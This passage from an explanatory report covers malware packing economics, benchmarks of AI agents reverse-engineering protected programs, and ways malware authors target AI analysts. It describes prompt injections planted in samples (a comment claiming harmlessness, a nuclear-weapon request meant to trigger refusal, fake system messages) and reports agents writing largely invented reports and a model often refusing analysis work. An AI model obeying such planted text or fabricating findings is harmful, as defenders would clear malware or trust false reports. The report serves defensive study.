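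Experts needed 92 minutes on average for both programs and novices needed 340. The gap is partly a result of the grouping, because the researchers counted only people who finished within about 172 minutes as experts. But the recordings also show a difference in method. Only 94 of the 155 blocks of code mattered for the solution, and the typical expert never looked at 24 blocks, while the typical novice skipped six.

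At the experts' average speed, a program of 10,000 lines would take 43 hours to read. Analysts can avoid this by using a decompiler and leaving most of a large program unread. Decompiled code is still slow to read, though. Votipka and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took 39 minutes on average to answer common questions about snippets of under 150 lines. Obfuscation probably hurts experts most by making it harder to tell which code they can skip, but *RE-Mind* didn't test this.

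Packing adds work before analysts can read the code. Seven of the 21 analysts interviewed by Yong Wong and colleagues described unpacking as time-consuming, and three said they learned nothing useful about the malware from it. Eight said they spent much of their time deciding whether functions in two programs were the same. A match lets them reuse earlier work.

Analysts also save time by choosing what to read. Ten of the 21 prioritized newer malware. At one company, the interviewed analyst's team received only samples that needed unpacking or were too complicated for a simple text search.

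### Many files, far fewer programs

*SRE Bench* (2026), Vals AI's test of AI agents, reports that about 732,000 new malicious samples appear every day, but gives no source for the figure. Even if each analyst read 20 samples a week, the top of the usual range, reading every new one would take about 256,000 analysts. AI agents would also be expensive, since a single attempt in the test cost between about $7 and more than $130.

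A new sample is usually just a file that nobody has recorded before. If an author packs one program a hundred times with different keys, a count of files goes up by a hundred. The Australian Signals Directorate says that one packing service can turn a single piece of malware into hundreds of files with different signatures. Each file stops being useful once scanners recognise it, and repacking an old program takes much less work than writing a new one, so authors repack, and most new samples are variants.

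This leaves analysts with much less work than the daily count suggests, as long as they can recognise what the variants share. Szappanos reports that in VirusBuster's large collection, 800 definitions for whole families caught 60,000 samples, an average of 75 each, while definitions written for a particular sample averaged fewer than two.

### When an unpacker pays for itself

The same arithmetic applies to unpacking. Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. An author spends 80 hours writing a packer, and an analyst spends 40 hours writing a tool that unpacks it:

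| Samples that use the packer | Author's time per sample | Analyst's time per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 hours | 40 hours |
| 100 | 48 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 10,000 | 28.8 seconds | 14.4 seconds |

Popularity reduces the author's effort per sample as fast as the analyst's, so neither side gains on the other, but it does determine whether the analyst's work is worthwhile. A company can unpack everything at 14.4 seconds per sample, but at 40 hours it will do the work only for an important case, such as a break-in at a government ministry, and leave everyone else's samples unread.

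The author can gain the advantage by changing the packer often. Suppose the author needs one hour to make a change that breaks the unpacker, and the analyst needs eight hours to repair it. If 10,000 samples use the new version, the repair averages 2.9 seconds per sample. If the author changes the packer after every ten samples, the analyst spends 48 minutes per sample while the author spends only six, and the analyst soon falls behind.

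This works only if each change requires a new repair. An unpacker that detects when a program executes memory it has written may keep working through a hundred new versions of a simple packer, while a method that depends on the exact bytes of the stub may fail on the next one. Analysts therefore gain the most from studying what the author would find hard to change.

Sharing tools also reduces the time spent per sample. Suppose ten companies each receive 1,000 of the 10,000 samples. If each writes its own unpacker, they spend 400 hours in total, or 144 seconds per sample. If one writes the unpacker and gives it to the others, the total falls back to 40 hours, or 14.4 seconds per sample. Two of the analysts Yong Wong and colleagues interviewed already sent samples to outside unpacking services such as UnpacMe, which can share the work across companies like this.

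Sharing samples helps companies decide which packers are worth the work of unpacking. A company with one copy of a packed file can't tell whether the packer is rare, but if other companies have thousands of files like it, a week spent on an unpacker is easier to justify. Sharing helps little with a packer that appears only once, because nobody else has a file to unpack. Publishing an unpacker has the drawback of showing the packer's author what to change.

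Sharing signatures for individual files helps less, because the criminal may have packed the malware again by the time defenders receive one. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that defenders end up exchanging more and more signatures that are each less useful. It thinks analysts who write file signatures are probably being outpaced, and recommends that they concentrate on how crypted files behave.

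### Do attackers always have the cheaper side?

For widely used packers, reading can be cheaper than hiding, because one unpacker works on many samples. A customer might pay $5 to pack one file, and an analyst might need 40 hours to write the unpacker. If the analyst's time costs $100 an hour (another invented number), the unpacker costs $4,000. Spread over 10,000 samples, that is 40 cents each. People often say that attack is cheap and defence is expensive, but setting the $5 against the 40 hours doesn't show this, because it compares one customer's share of the packer's cost with the whole cost of the unpacker.

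The claim is more convincing for a packer made for a few victims. Its author has to do all the development work for those few, but the analyst also has to do all the analysis, possibly with only one sample and no earlier work to reuse. The author can also decide how much protection the target is worth, while the analyst learns how difficult the job is only after starting it.

Attackers' most dependable advantage is time. They can test a file on current scanners before releasing it, but analysts can't start until they have a copy. If the analyst in the example works eight hours a day, building the unpacker takes five working days, and a file with a three-day guarantee may have done its damage by then. The analyst can still use the finished tool to show the victim what the malware took, and it will work on later samples if the author hasn't changed the packer.

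## How well do AI agents read protected programs?

AI agents could make skilled reading much cheaper, because they do some of an analyst's work in minutes. An agent is a language model connected to the tools a human analyst uses, such as a decompiler and a debugger. It works in a loop:

1. The model receives the task and a list of tools.
2. It writes a command, for example a request to decompile the function at a certain address.
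3. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the output to the text the model works from.
4. The model uses the longer text to choose its next command. This may be a script of its own, such as a Python copy of the program's decryption routine that it runs on the encrypted bytes.
5. After dozens or hundreds of rounds, the model submits an answer or a report.

The model can work from only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is called its context window and is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

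### Small programs without heavy protection

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with 48 people who had worked on the same two programs for an earlier study. One program, RPC, communicates through a private encrypted protocol, and the other, Secrets, manages encrypted files. Solving the challenges meant finding weaknesses such as a password generated from the time of day. The challenges don't test heavy protection, because agents and people could decompile both programs directly in IDA. Neither group could run the programs.

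Each reader could earn up to seven points per program for understanding how it worked. The models had five tries at each. Another model, GPT-5.1, graded their reports, and its verdicts agreed with those of human graders on 94.5% of a sample of 200 answers. The average scores were:

| Reader | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Ten weakest people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
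| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The results rule out that GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 or Kimi K3 is more than one point worse than the ten best people on either program. These three models took about 11 minutes per program, while the ten best people took 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets. The source code of both programs was public before some models finished training, so those models may have seen it. That could have helped the best three, but it wouldn't explain why the other six did so much worse.

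The three models not in the table scored almost nothing on RPC. Across all nine models, 17 runs earned no points. In 12 of those, the model made at most two useful tool calls and then wrote a full report that was largely invented. An analyst would need to check such a report against the code to notice this.

The best agents also read differently from people. On RPC, people usually moved between functions that call each other, and 86% of their views were of functions they had already seen. Agents jumped to unconnected functions in 82% of their moves and rarely went back. Both groups looked at more than 90% of the program. People kept track of their findings by renaming functions and adding comments in IDA, which the best agents never did, probably because everything they had read was still in their context window.

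This strategy works only if the program fits in the model's context window. Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 ordinary Windows and Linux programs and counted the tokens. Even a million-token window was too small for 1.9% of the Linux system programs and 39.1% of the Windows applications. Disassembled code took up about twice as many tokens as decompiled code.

They had filtered out packed programs, and obfuscation would probably make the limit a bigger problem. An agent that reads nearly everything has to fit in the junk code too, and it has to read the longer disassembly if the decompiler fails.

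### Building a test with protection

Spence and colleagues published SRE-Bench in August 2026 to test agents on larger programs that their makers had tried to protect. They wrote 19 programs from scratch, which took more than 5,000 hours of expert work, and kept the code private. The programs average about 16,900 lines, compared with 36 to 526 in earlier reverse-engineering tests for agents.

A trial with three file compressors shows why the benchmark uses one written for it. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fully solved every build of a private compressor of about 1,100 lines. They also fully solved every build of a widely used compressor with about 200 changed lines, for less than $3 per attempt. On the benchmark's own compressor, an attempt cost $24 with GPT-5.5 and $31 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.5 fully solved only three of the eight builds. The models could easily solve a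 small program that was new to them or a large one that was mostly familiar.

The benchmark has four programs each for network protocols, games, file formats and malware, written in C, C++, Rust and Go. Each of the 16 programs comes in eight unprotected and eight protected builds, which makes 256 binaries. Three firmware programs, which run directly on a device's chip, add two binaries each, for a total of 262. Each binary has six tasks, which makes 1,572 in all.

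A grading program checks the results, so the agent gets no credit for a report that is only plausible. For the file formats, the agent has to write a decoder that restores six archives exactly. For the games, it has to find six hidden behaviours and submit the moves that trigger them.

The protected builds use 44 defences, more than half of which have no public implementation. Many draw on ideas from older protectors, but Spence and colleagues changed how the program responds to an observer. An ordinary anti-debugging check is a yes-or-no decision, which an analyst can remove by changing one instruction. In these builds, the program uses the result to calculate a decryption key.

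Take the toy virus body from earlier, encrypted with the key 5A. Suppose the program adds the result of a debugger check to the key, 0 for no debugger and 1 for a debugger:

```
no debugger   key 5A   EE 16 97 7B  becomes  B4 4C CD 21
debugger      key 5B   EE 16 97 7B  becomes  B5 4D CC 20
```

The second row differs from the original program and will fail when it runs, without showing the analyst which check caused the failure. In the toy example an analyst could guess the right value, but the benchmark's programs combine many measurements in their keys.

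All eight protection settings also run the loader's decisions on a private instruction set. Five decrypt the program one memory page at a time and later remove pages from memory, much as Armadillo does. Four get a key from a licence server at every run, so the file alone isn't enough to decrypt the program.

### What protection did to the scores

In the main test, eight models used the same simple software for calling tools, with a limit of 500 steps and six hours per binary. The model makers' safeguards against misuse stayed on. The last two columns divide everything spent on a group of binaries by the number of tasks completed:

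| Model | Tasks completed | Binaries fully solved | Cost per binary | Cost per completed task, unprotected | Cost per completed task, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.4% | 82.3% | $13.50 | $2.15 | $3.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 31.5% | $42.50 | $6.52 | $22.39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43.0% | 26.9% | $34.70 | $6.93 | $105.79 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.8% | 12.5% | $23.60 | $7.22 | $66.98 |
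| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 3.8% | $17.80 | $11.02 | $138.54 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14.2% | 0.8% | $0.50 | $0.34 | $6.77 |
| Grok 4.5 | 7.6% | 0.9% | $13.50 | $18.56 | $654.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4% | 0% | $26.60 | $79.51 | none completed |

The first version of the paper covered only five of these models, and Sol was the best of them. Spence and colleagues concluded then that reverse engineering remained "largely unsolved". The revised version added Astra, which completed most of the tasks at about a third of Sol's cost.

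To isolate the effect of protection, the researchers compared protected binaries with unprotected ones compiled in the same way. Sol's average fell from 4.69 out of six tasks to 2.50. Claude Fable 5.1 did better than Sol without protection, averaging 5.33, but its average fell to 0.32 with protection. Fable could evidently understand the programs' code but not get past the protection to reach it. Astra's average fell by only 0.10 tasks.

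Sol completed more than three tasks on average under each of the three settings that decrypt the whole program at the start, but fewer than 2.5 under each of the five that decrypt it page by page. Astra's scores ranged from 5.25 to 6.00 and showed no such pattern.

Removing function names, as most malware authors do, lowered the four weakest models' scores on unprotected binaries by 50–71%. Scores for Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 fell by 10–15%, and Astra's did not fall. The weaker models seem to have relied on the names to guess what a function did. Compiler optimisation, which has traditionally made programs harder for people to read, made almost no difference to the four strongest models.

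Only 181 of Astra's 262 attempts in this test produced something to grade, mainly because the model often refused the work on safety grounds. It fully solved 149 binaries, or 82.3% of the graded ones but 56.9% of the whole set. None of the 64 game binaries received a grade, and games later turned out to be Astra's weakest category.

### The malware category

The benchmark uses harmless imitations of malware. Each program hides its process, arranges to survive a restart, pretends to mine cryptocurrency, encrypts test files, contacts a server on the same machine and imitates a worm. The agent has to write a clean-up tool. For each of the six behaviours, the tool earns a point only if it removes the effects permanently and leaves harmless files alone. Names, paths and keys change with every run, so the tool can't rely on a list of files to delete.

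Most models did worst in this category. Sol completed 2.06 tasks on average, compared with 4.88 for network protocols and 4.16 for file formats. Sol's results for each binary, published by Vals AI, which hosts the benchmark, show that much of the difficulty came from protection. In the unprotected build used for comparison, Sol averaged 4.0 tasks on the four malware programs. It averaged 0.47 on their 32 protected versions and scored zero on 27 of them.

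The results for the malware written in C are typical. When the malware was unprotected, Sol completed five of the six tasks for about $20. The eight protected versions cost between $27 and $55 each, and Sol completed no tasks on six of them. It still completed five tasks on one version that got its key from the licence server.

The strict grading explains part of the low scores. If an agent's tool removes a fake miner but leaves behind the file that restarts it, the agent gets no credit for that behaviour, however well it understood the program. When Anthropic added one sentence to the instructions explaining how the grader judged a clean-up, the share of all the benchmark's binaries that Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved in a single attempt rose from 76.3% to 82.1%. Some of the earlier failures therefore happened because the model misunderstood the assignment.

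### Why Sol has two sets of scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that Astra solved 88.0% of SRE-Bench in one attempt and 99.2% within four. It reported 55.9% and 68.7% for Sol, compared with 31.5% in the main test. OpenAI describes these figures as shares of "tasks", but the revised paper shows that they count only binaries in which all six tasks succeeded. They aren't comparable with Sol's 61.4%, which includes credit for partly solved binaries.

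The rest of the difference comes from the conditions. OpenAI switched off the safeguards, removed the limits on steps and time, and ran the models in Codex, its own software for agents:

| Result for one attempt | Main test | Without limits or safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Sol, tasks completed | 61.4% | 83.9% |
| Sol, binaries fully solved | 31.5% | 55.8% |
| Astra, tasks completed | 92.4% | 97.0% |
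| Astra, binaries fully solved | 82.3% | 88.0% |

The paper's figure for Sol differs from OpenAI's by a tenth of a point. Sol did much better with more reasoning effort, fully solving 55.8% of binaries at the maximum setting but only 5.8% at medium.

OpenAI's comparison also lists Claude Opus 5 at 12.5%, the same as its result in the main test. If the figure comes from that test, the table compares a model tested with limits to two tested without them. Anthropic's later Opus 5.5, also tested without limits or safeguards, reached 82.1% in one attempt and 98.1% within four, close to Astra. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 reached 53.9% in one attempt and 61.8% within four.

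Astra's advantage over Sol was largest on malware and games. Averaged over the four programming languages, Sol fully solved about 94% of the network-protocol binaries and about 94% of the file-format binaries in one attempt, but only 20% of the malware and 12.5% of the games. Astra solved 88% of the malware and 68% of the games. Even without the limits, protection lowered Sol's rate from 63.5% to about 47%. Astra's rate fell from 88.7% to about 87%.

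The 99.2% figure depends on the grader, so it should be read with care. Astra made four attempts at each binary. All four succeeded on 191 binaries, three on 33, two on 23, one on 13 and none on two. That makes 922 successes in 1,048 attempts, or 88.0%. At least one attempt succeeded on 260 of the 262 binaries, or 99.2%.

An analyst with an unknown program has no grader to identify the correct attempt. On 69 binaries, Astra produced both correct and incorrect solutions, and nobody tested whether it could tell them apart. This matters less when the analyst can check the answer, for example by running a decoder on an encrypted file or comparing a server address with recorded network traffic. A report that a program has no further hidden functions is much harder to check.

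### What an attempt costs, and who can make one

Astra spent 18 minutes and $13.50 on an average binary in the main test. In the earlier example of a packer that changes after every ten samples, the analyst's repairs cost $80 per sample at $100 an hour. An agent that could open each sample for $13.50 would remove much of the malware author's advantage, because it could start again with every new version and still cost less than the analyst's repairs.

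At this price, reading all of the about 732,000 new samples would still cost almost $10 million a day. Defenders would therefore do better to recognise variants with cheaper methods and use the agent only for the rest.

An inexpensive model doesn't help an analyst if it refuses to analyse malware. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk and released it with strong restrictions. At launch, defenders could use it to review and patch code, but OpenAI planned to allow malware analysis, among other uses, only later through a separate programme. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, for a short time in June 2026 the most capable models of two leading companies were available only with some form of US government clearance. Published scores from tests without safeguards therefore show what a model can do, but an ordinary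 analyst may not have access to the same abilities.

### Real malware

*Humans vs. Machines* used neither malware nor heavy protection. SRE-Bench has strong protection, but its malware is artificial, and its protected programs run only on Linux. Its private instruction set covers only the loader's decisions, so an agent that gets past the loader doesn't have to translate the rest of the program. In a program like FinFisher, by contrast, the malware's own code runs on an interpreter. Some SRE-Bench programs contain small interpreters that the agent has to understand, but understanding them is only part of the task.

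In 2025, Microsoft tested an agent called Project Ire on real malware. The agent examines a file with decompilers and other tools, collects evidence and decides whether the file is malicious. On a public collection of Windows drivers, 98% of the files it flagged were malicious (precision), and it flagged 83% of the malicious files (recall).

The harder test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's automated systems had failed to classify and that would otherwise have gone to human experts. The agent's precision was 89%, so an expert could usually trust it when it flagged a file as malicious. But its recall was only 26%, which means it missed about three of every four malicious files, so an expert still had to check the files it didn't flag.

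The selection favored difficult files, so the low recall doesn't apply to malware in general. Microsoft also ran the test about a year before Sol and Astra appeared, and newer agents may do much better. But Project Ire only had to reach a verdict, which may require less understanding than building the clean-up tools in SRE-Bench. Its results also don't separate protected files from unprotected ones, so we can't tell whether the agent missed malware because it couldn't unpack the code or because it misjudged code it had read.

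## How do malware authors use AI against readers?

Some malware authors have begun adding text to their programs meant for the language models that defenders use to read the code. Others are trying tools that increase the resources an agent needs to analyse a program, or using AI to write the malware.

### Text addressed to the model

When an analyst asks a model whether a script is malicious, the software combines the question and the script into one text. If the script contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it as if the analyst had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Disassemblers have a similar weakness, since they can mistake data for code.

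Fetterman, of Cisco's research group Talos, examined 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a machine. Its author added a two-line comment at the top telling AI models that the script was harmless and only generated prime numbers. Comments have no effect when a script runs, so adding this one took the author almost no effort. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors, so one signature for the comment would catch all ten scripts.

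In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. If runs were independent, three in a row would go wrong only 4.3% of the time (0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35), so a defender could run the analysis three times and follow up if any run flagged the code as suspicious. But the average could also be 35% if the techniques nearly always worked on one model and almost never on others. In that case, switching to a different model would help much more than rerunning the first.

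### Provoking a refusal

Some planted text is also meant to stop the analysis altogether. ESET found an example in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. The script downloads MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses to deliver further malware. The attackers had put a request for help building a nuclear weapon in a comment. Language models normally refuse such requests, and the attackers apparently hoped a model would stop there, before it reached the malicious code. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker. In other recent attacks, the group checked whether analysis tools such as IDA were running.

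A backdoor for Macs carries a more elaborate version. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes 38 fake system messages in the program, about 3.5 KB of text in all, about expired sessions, full disks, a lack of memory and repeated failures. Their formatting imitates the markers that analysis software puts around its own text, so an AI agent might take them for reports about its own session and give up. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, links the program with high confidence to North Korean activity.

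The program has few other defences against analysis, and SentinelLABS could read most of it. The analysts found a remote shell and a script that copies browser data and the Mac's stored passwords. Neither they nor an AI could recover the encryption key or the access token for the program's Telegram channel from the file, because the operator supplies both when the program runs.

ESET also mentions a malicious JavaScript package in which a short phrase appears tens of thousands of times before the harmful code. The repetition was probably meant to fill the model's context window before it reached the code.

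### Has any product been fooled?

The reports on GuardBreaker and Gaslight show what the attackers intended, but neither describes a product that failed. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that public reporting names no model or security product that GuardBreaker got past. News coverage can make such attacks sound more successful. Ferreira's *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (June 2026) ran under a headline stating that scanners skip the malicious code, but SentinelLABS describes the planted text in Hades only as a way to pollute AI-assisted analysis.

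VirusTotal's static engines didn't detect Gaslight for at least a month after someone uploaded it in May 2026. This doesn't show that the fake messages worked, because their author aimed them at language models, and the engines could have missed the file even without the messages.

The lack of known failures is only weak evidence that products resist these tricks. A company may not find out that its scanner has cleared a malicious file, and has little reason to announce it if it does. Talos's tests show that planted text can work on at least some models.

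### Evidence, never instruction

Fetterman tells defenders to treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. Such text can even help them, because developers of innocent programs rarely have a reason to tell an AI scanner that their code is harmless. Fetterman argues that planted text is always detectable because it must be in plain language for a model to read it.

That may be too optimistic, because a model can understand wording that a search for fixed phrases would miss. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* demonstrates ways to find planted instructions in a decompiler's output. It also explores how attackers could disguise the instructions and how defenders could respond.

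Models can't follow Fetterman's rule reliably because, as ESET points out, they have no dependable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content. The surrounding software can help by keeping some of the sample away from the model, for example by deleting a script's comments. This would remove the text in FRUITSHELL and GuardBreaker but not the messages in Gaslight, which are part of the compiled program.

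Defenders also need a rule for files on which the model gives no verdict. Suppose a company's model examines 1,000 files a day, clears 980, flags ten and refuses to analyse the other ten. If the company blocks only the flagged files, the ten unanalysed files get through, so an attacker can get malware through by provoking a refusal. ESET therefore advises companies to run further checks whenever a model gives no result, and never to rely on a single model's verdict that code is safe.

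A refusal doesn't show that a file is malicious either, because AI companies' safeguards also interrupt ordinary reverse engineering. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (2026) reports that OpenAI has locked accounts on its coding agent Codex. When Anthropic's safeguards flag a request in Claude Code as related to cybersecurity, the software sends it to an older model, which then handles the rest of the session unless the user switches back. If an attacker's planted text triggered this switch, a weaker model might end up reading the malware, even if no model refused.

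### Making a program expensive to read

Makers of legitimate software have also built protection against AI. In October 2026 people were using Reverse Engineer Anything (REA), a tool that connects coding agents to analysis software, to take apart things like the firmware of their televisions. Late that month the developer Timo Zhang released Blind LLM Agents (BLA), which is meant to stop agents from analysing and copying commercial programs.

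According to Botmonster Tech's *BLA makes AI reverse engineering agents give up on your app* (2026), BLA inflates files beyond the size and nesting limits in REA's analysers. In live tests, files in nine formats made REA stop with an error. But REA's makers could raise those limits, or an agent could use another tool.

Malware authors soon seemed to be trying BLA too. CBINEWS's *本用于对抗AI逆向工程的工具，正被拿来藏匿恶意代码* (2026) describes a SentinelLABS study by Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro. Between 31 October and 17 November, SentinelLABS found 210 files on VirusTotal that matched its detection rule for BLA. At least five antivirus engines had flagged 32 of them.

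Two of the files looked like test versions of a banking Trojan, probably variants of a Brazilian toolkit called Kremlin. They posed as part of SentinelOne's own security software, although they were about 3 MB and the real program is about 47 MB. The same person or group had uploaded both, and VirusTotal listed no address from which a victim might have downloaded them. They are therefore evidence of experiments with BLA rather than attacks.

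SentinelLABS gave one of the two files to an agent that already had a description of BLA's decoys. The agent recovered the malware's core behaviour without running the file. The researchers then tested agents on two sample files from BLA's benchmark, with and without such a description, and limited each attempt to 4 million tokens or 80 model responses. Agents found the main facts about the files in both cases, but without the description they reached the limit before finishing their reports.

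SentinelLABS's *The Latest Threat Research and Intelligence* concludes that BLA "slows but fails to stop analysis". The comparison shows how much it helps an agent to know BLA's tricks in advance, but not how much longer a protected file takes to analyze than an unprotected one.

BLA's makers say that agents use up to 2,800 times as many tokens on protected files, but Botmonster Tech notes that nobody has independently confirmed this. The SentinelLABS test suggests that the factor was far lower for the two benchmark files. If it had been 2,800, an agent with 4 million tokens for the protected file would have got no further than it could with about 1,400 tokens on the unprotected one. That is about two pages of text, hardly enough to read a program and work out what it does.

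The protection also didn't stop ordinary scanners. Nineteen engines on VirusTotal flagged each of the two Trojan files, and at least ten flagged 31 of 34 related builds. SentinelLABS adds that BLA's traps can serve as signatures. But 178 of the 210 matching files had fewer than five detections, so many may be legitimate. Blocking every file that uses BLA would cause the same problem VirusBuster had with UPack.

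Other tests of protection against agents have had mixed results. Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues ran three agents on 24 reverse-engineering puzzles from hacking contests. From the agents' failures, they identified four weaknesses: biases from training, too much trust in what the agents observed, limited context, and a tendency to stick with a plan. An inflated file exploits the limited context, and Gaslight's fake messages exploit the trust.

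The French security company Quarkslab tested AI agents after a customer said that AI had put an end to obfuscation. *Defeating AI assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to* describes the test, in which researchers gave agents a series of increasingly protected programs for ARM processors and asked them to recover hidden text. The researchers concluded that the customer was "not right, but not entirely wrong either".

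### AI-written malware in practice

Public collections contain plenty of malware with some connection to AI, but little of it seems to reach victims. McBroom (2026), in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, analysed 405 samples for Unit 42. They ranged from programs that posed as AI products to malware in which a model chose the next action. Only 12 had appeared on customers' machines running the company's endpoint security product, and about 97% existed only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal. Most were demonstrations, security tests or researchers' uploads.

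McBroom reports that Palo Alto Networks' products blocked every sample sent to a customer, and that AI changed how the code was written but not how it ran. But the company sells these products and can count only attacks on its own customers. The collection also includes only samples that someone had linked to AI, so it could miss malware by skilled authors, who may leave no sign of having used AI.

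Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) similarly finds that capable criminals leave far fewer traces on public forums than beginners do. Its main example is VoidLink, Linux malware that it calls the first documented case of AI producing truly advanced malware ready for use. The developer was a security expert who gave the AI detailed specifications, and the result looked like the work of a professional team. The Unit 42 figures, however, suggest that most known AI-linked samples aren't part of real attacks.

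### Polymorphism with a cheaper engine

An attacker who asks a model to rewrite a program for every victim is using server-side polymorphism with a different engine. A model can also rewrite the source code, which leaves no constant body for an emulator to uncover. Metamorphic viruses did this 25 years ago, but few authors were willing or able to write an engine like Simile's, and a model may make writing one unnecessary.

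Rewriting malware's code doesn't change what it has to do, so detectors that watch behaviour still have something to look for. Rewriting would weaken signatures for individual files the most, but packing services had already weakened them.

Some malware calls a model while running on the victim's machine and has it generate malicious code, so an analyst who has only the file can't read that code. Malware that keeps its most important part on a server presents a similar problem. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro discuss two programs that use a model this way in *LABScon25 Replay*: PromptLock, which is ransomware, and LameHug, which the Russian group APT28 used.

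But such a program has to carry its prompts and usually a key to the model's service. OffSeq's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* explains that defenders can search for both, and that the malware is brittle because it depends on an outside service. If the provider cancels the key, the malware can no longer get new code. The prompts may also help an analyst, because they describe in ordinary language what the author wanted the code to do.

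The malware CLOSEDQUORUM consults DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before choosing its next action, and can continue if one of them is unavailable, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). Its use of four services also lets defenders look for connections to any of them, instead of to just one.

So far, AI has most clearly helped attackers do familiar work faster. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found limited evidence of entirely new types of attack, but describes a group that used AI agents to revise its evasion methods faster than a human developer could have. Where Sophos examined an attacker's work in detail, AI mainly coordinated tasks and supported experiments. The method for getting past security products came from a structured cycle of tests, with a person reviewing the results.

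Faster changes help authors only if analysts don't speed up as much. In the earlier invented example, changing a packer took an author one hour and repairing the unpacker took an analyst eight. If AI makes both ten times faster, the change takes six minutes and the repair 48, so the author's advantage is still eight to one. If AI speeds up only the author, the advantage grows to 80 to one. If it speeds up only the analyst, the repair takes 48 minutes, which is less than the hour the change takes.

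## How far does the malware record apply to other hostile code?

Almost all the measurements so far come from collections of malware. Whether they apply to other hostile code depends on what the collections leave out and which of malware's circumstances helped people read it.

### What the collections leave out

Collections contain only malware that someone found. The missing programs probably include some of the best hidden, so the record makes hostile code look easier to detect and read than it is. Researchers can strengthen this bias when they try to keep harmless programs out. For their yearly collections, Maffia and colleagues kept only samples that at least ten scanners flagged, while some earlier studies had required only five. This also removed malware that most scanners missed. If malware authors who get past scanners also work harder to evade sandboxes, the true share of evasive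 malware in 2020 was higher than the 40.4% the researchers measured.

Scanners also supply many of the labels, which inflates the score of any scanner that researchers then test. Suppose 1,000 malicious files are in circulation, and enough scanners flag 700 of them for researchers to label those malicious. A product that detects 680 of the 700 and none of the other 300 scores 97% in the test, but its real detection rate is 68%. Packer identification has the same problem. Zhong and colleagues warn that programs trained on the output of older identification tools may repeat those tools' mistakes. If researchers then use the older tools to grade the programs, the shared mistakes count as correct answers.

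Researchers also prefer samples that their tools can handle, which makes hostile code look easier to read than it is. Zhong and colleagues chose Windows programs partly because unpackers support them best, and counted only packed files that some unpacker could open. When they measured how well programs sort malware into families, they kept only categories with more than 90 samples, which excluded rare malware. Roundy and Miller had to leave out the packers Themida and Armadillo.

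Published case studies have the opposite bias. Analysts write at length about programs like FinFisher and Gauss because those programs were hard to read, and they rarely write about a sample that took ten minutes to analyze.

Differences in method can affect estimates more than any of these biases. Maffia and colleagues cite both the study that found tricks aimed at the Anubis sandbox in 0.03% of samples and a later one that found attempts to evade it in 25.56%. Malware authors' habits are unlikely to have changed 850-fold. Comparisons within one collection are safer, because a bias that stays the same every year doesn't create a trend. The finding that custom packers grew no more complex between 2007 and 2014 is therefore more reliable than any single estimate of how much malware is packed.

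### What is special about malware

Malware normally has to run on machines its author doesn't control, so analysts can copy it and watch it run. If a program runs only on its author's server, outsiders can only observe how it behaves.

In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) tested how much a program's behaviour alone reveals by asking language models to reconstruct 75 hidden game-playing programs of 29 to 443 lines. A model could watch the hidden program play and write opponents to test its guesses. It then had to submit a program that made the same moves. The twelve models closed between 34% and 72% of the gap between a simple starting program's moves and the hidden program's. The hidden programs didn't conceal their strategies or react to being tested, so a hostile program would probably be harder to reconstruct. Behaviour that appears only in rare situations may also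 go unseen, as it does in a short sandbox run.

Analysts can also keep a copy of malware and try again for years. Kaspersky's work on FinFisher took eight months, and someone may still decrypt the Gauss payload. A reader with only one chance loses this advantage. Without limits or safeguards, GPT-6 Astra solved almost every SRE-Bench binary within four attempts, but 88% of them in one. If a reader has an 88% chance of judging each program correctly and its errors are independent, it has a 28% chance of judging ten in a row correctly.

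When the reader has a deadline, the author's protection only has to last until then. If a decision is due in five minutes, protection that takes an hour to remove works as well as protection that nobody can remove.

Antivirus companies can usually tolerate an error on one sample, even if the victim can't, because they can add a signature and protect everyone else. Errors are harder to tolerate in other decisions. Suppose one program in ten is hostile, and a reader misjudges 12% of programs of either kind. About 1.5% of the programs this reader accepts are hostile. If accepting a harmless program gains one point and accepting a hostile one loses ten, the reader gains about 0.8 points per accepted program. If accepting a hostile program loses 100 points instead, a reader with the same skill loses about 0.5 points per accepted program and would do better to refuse them all.

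### Games that need protection for a few weeks

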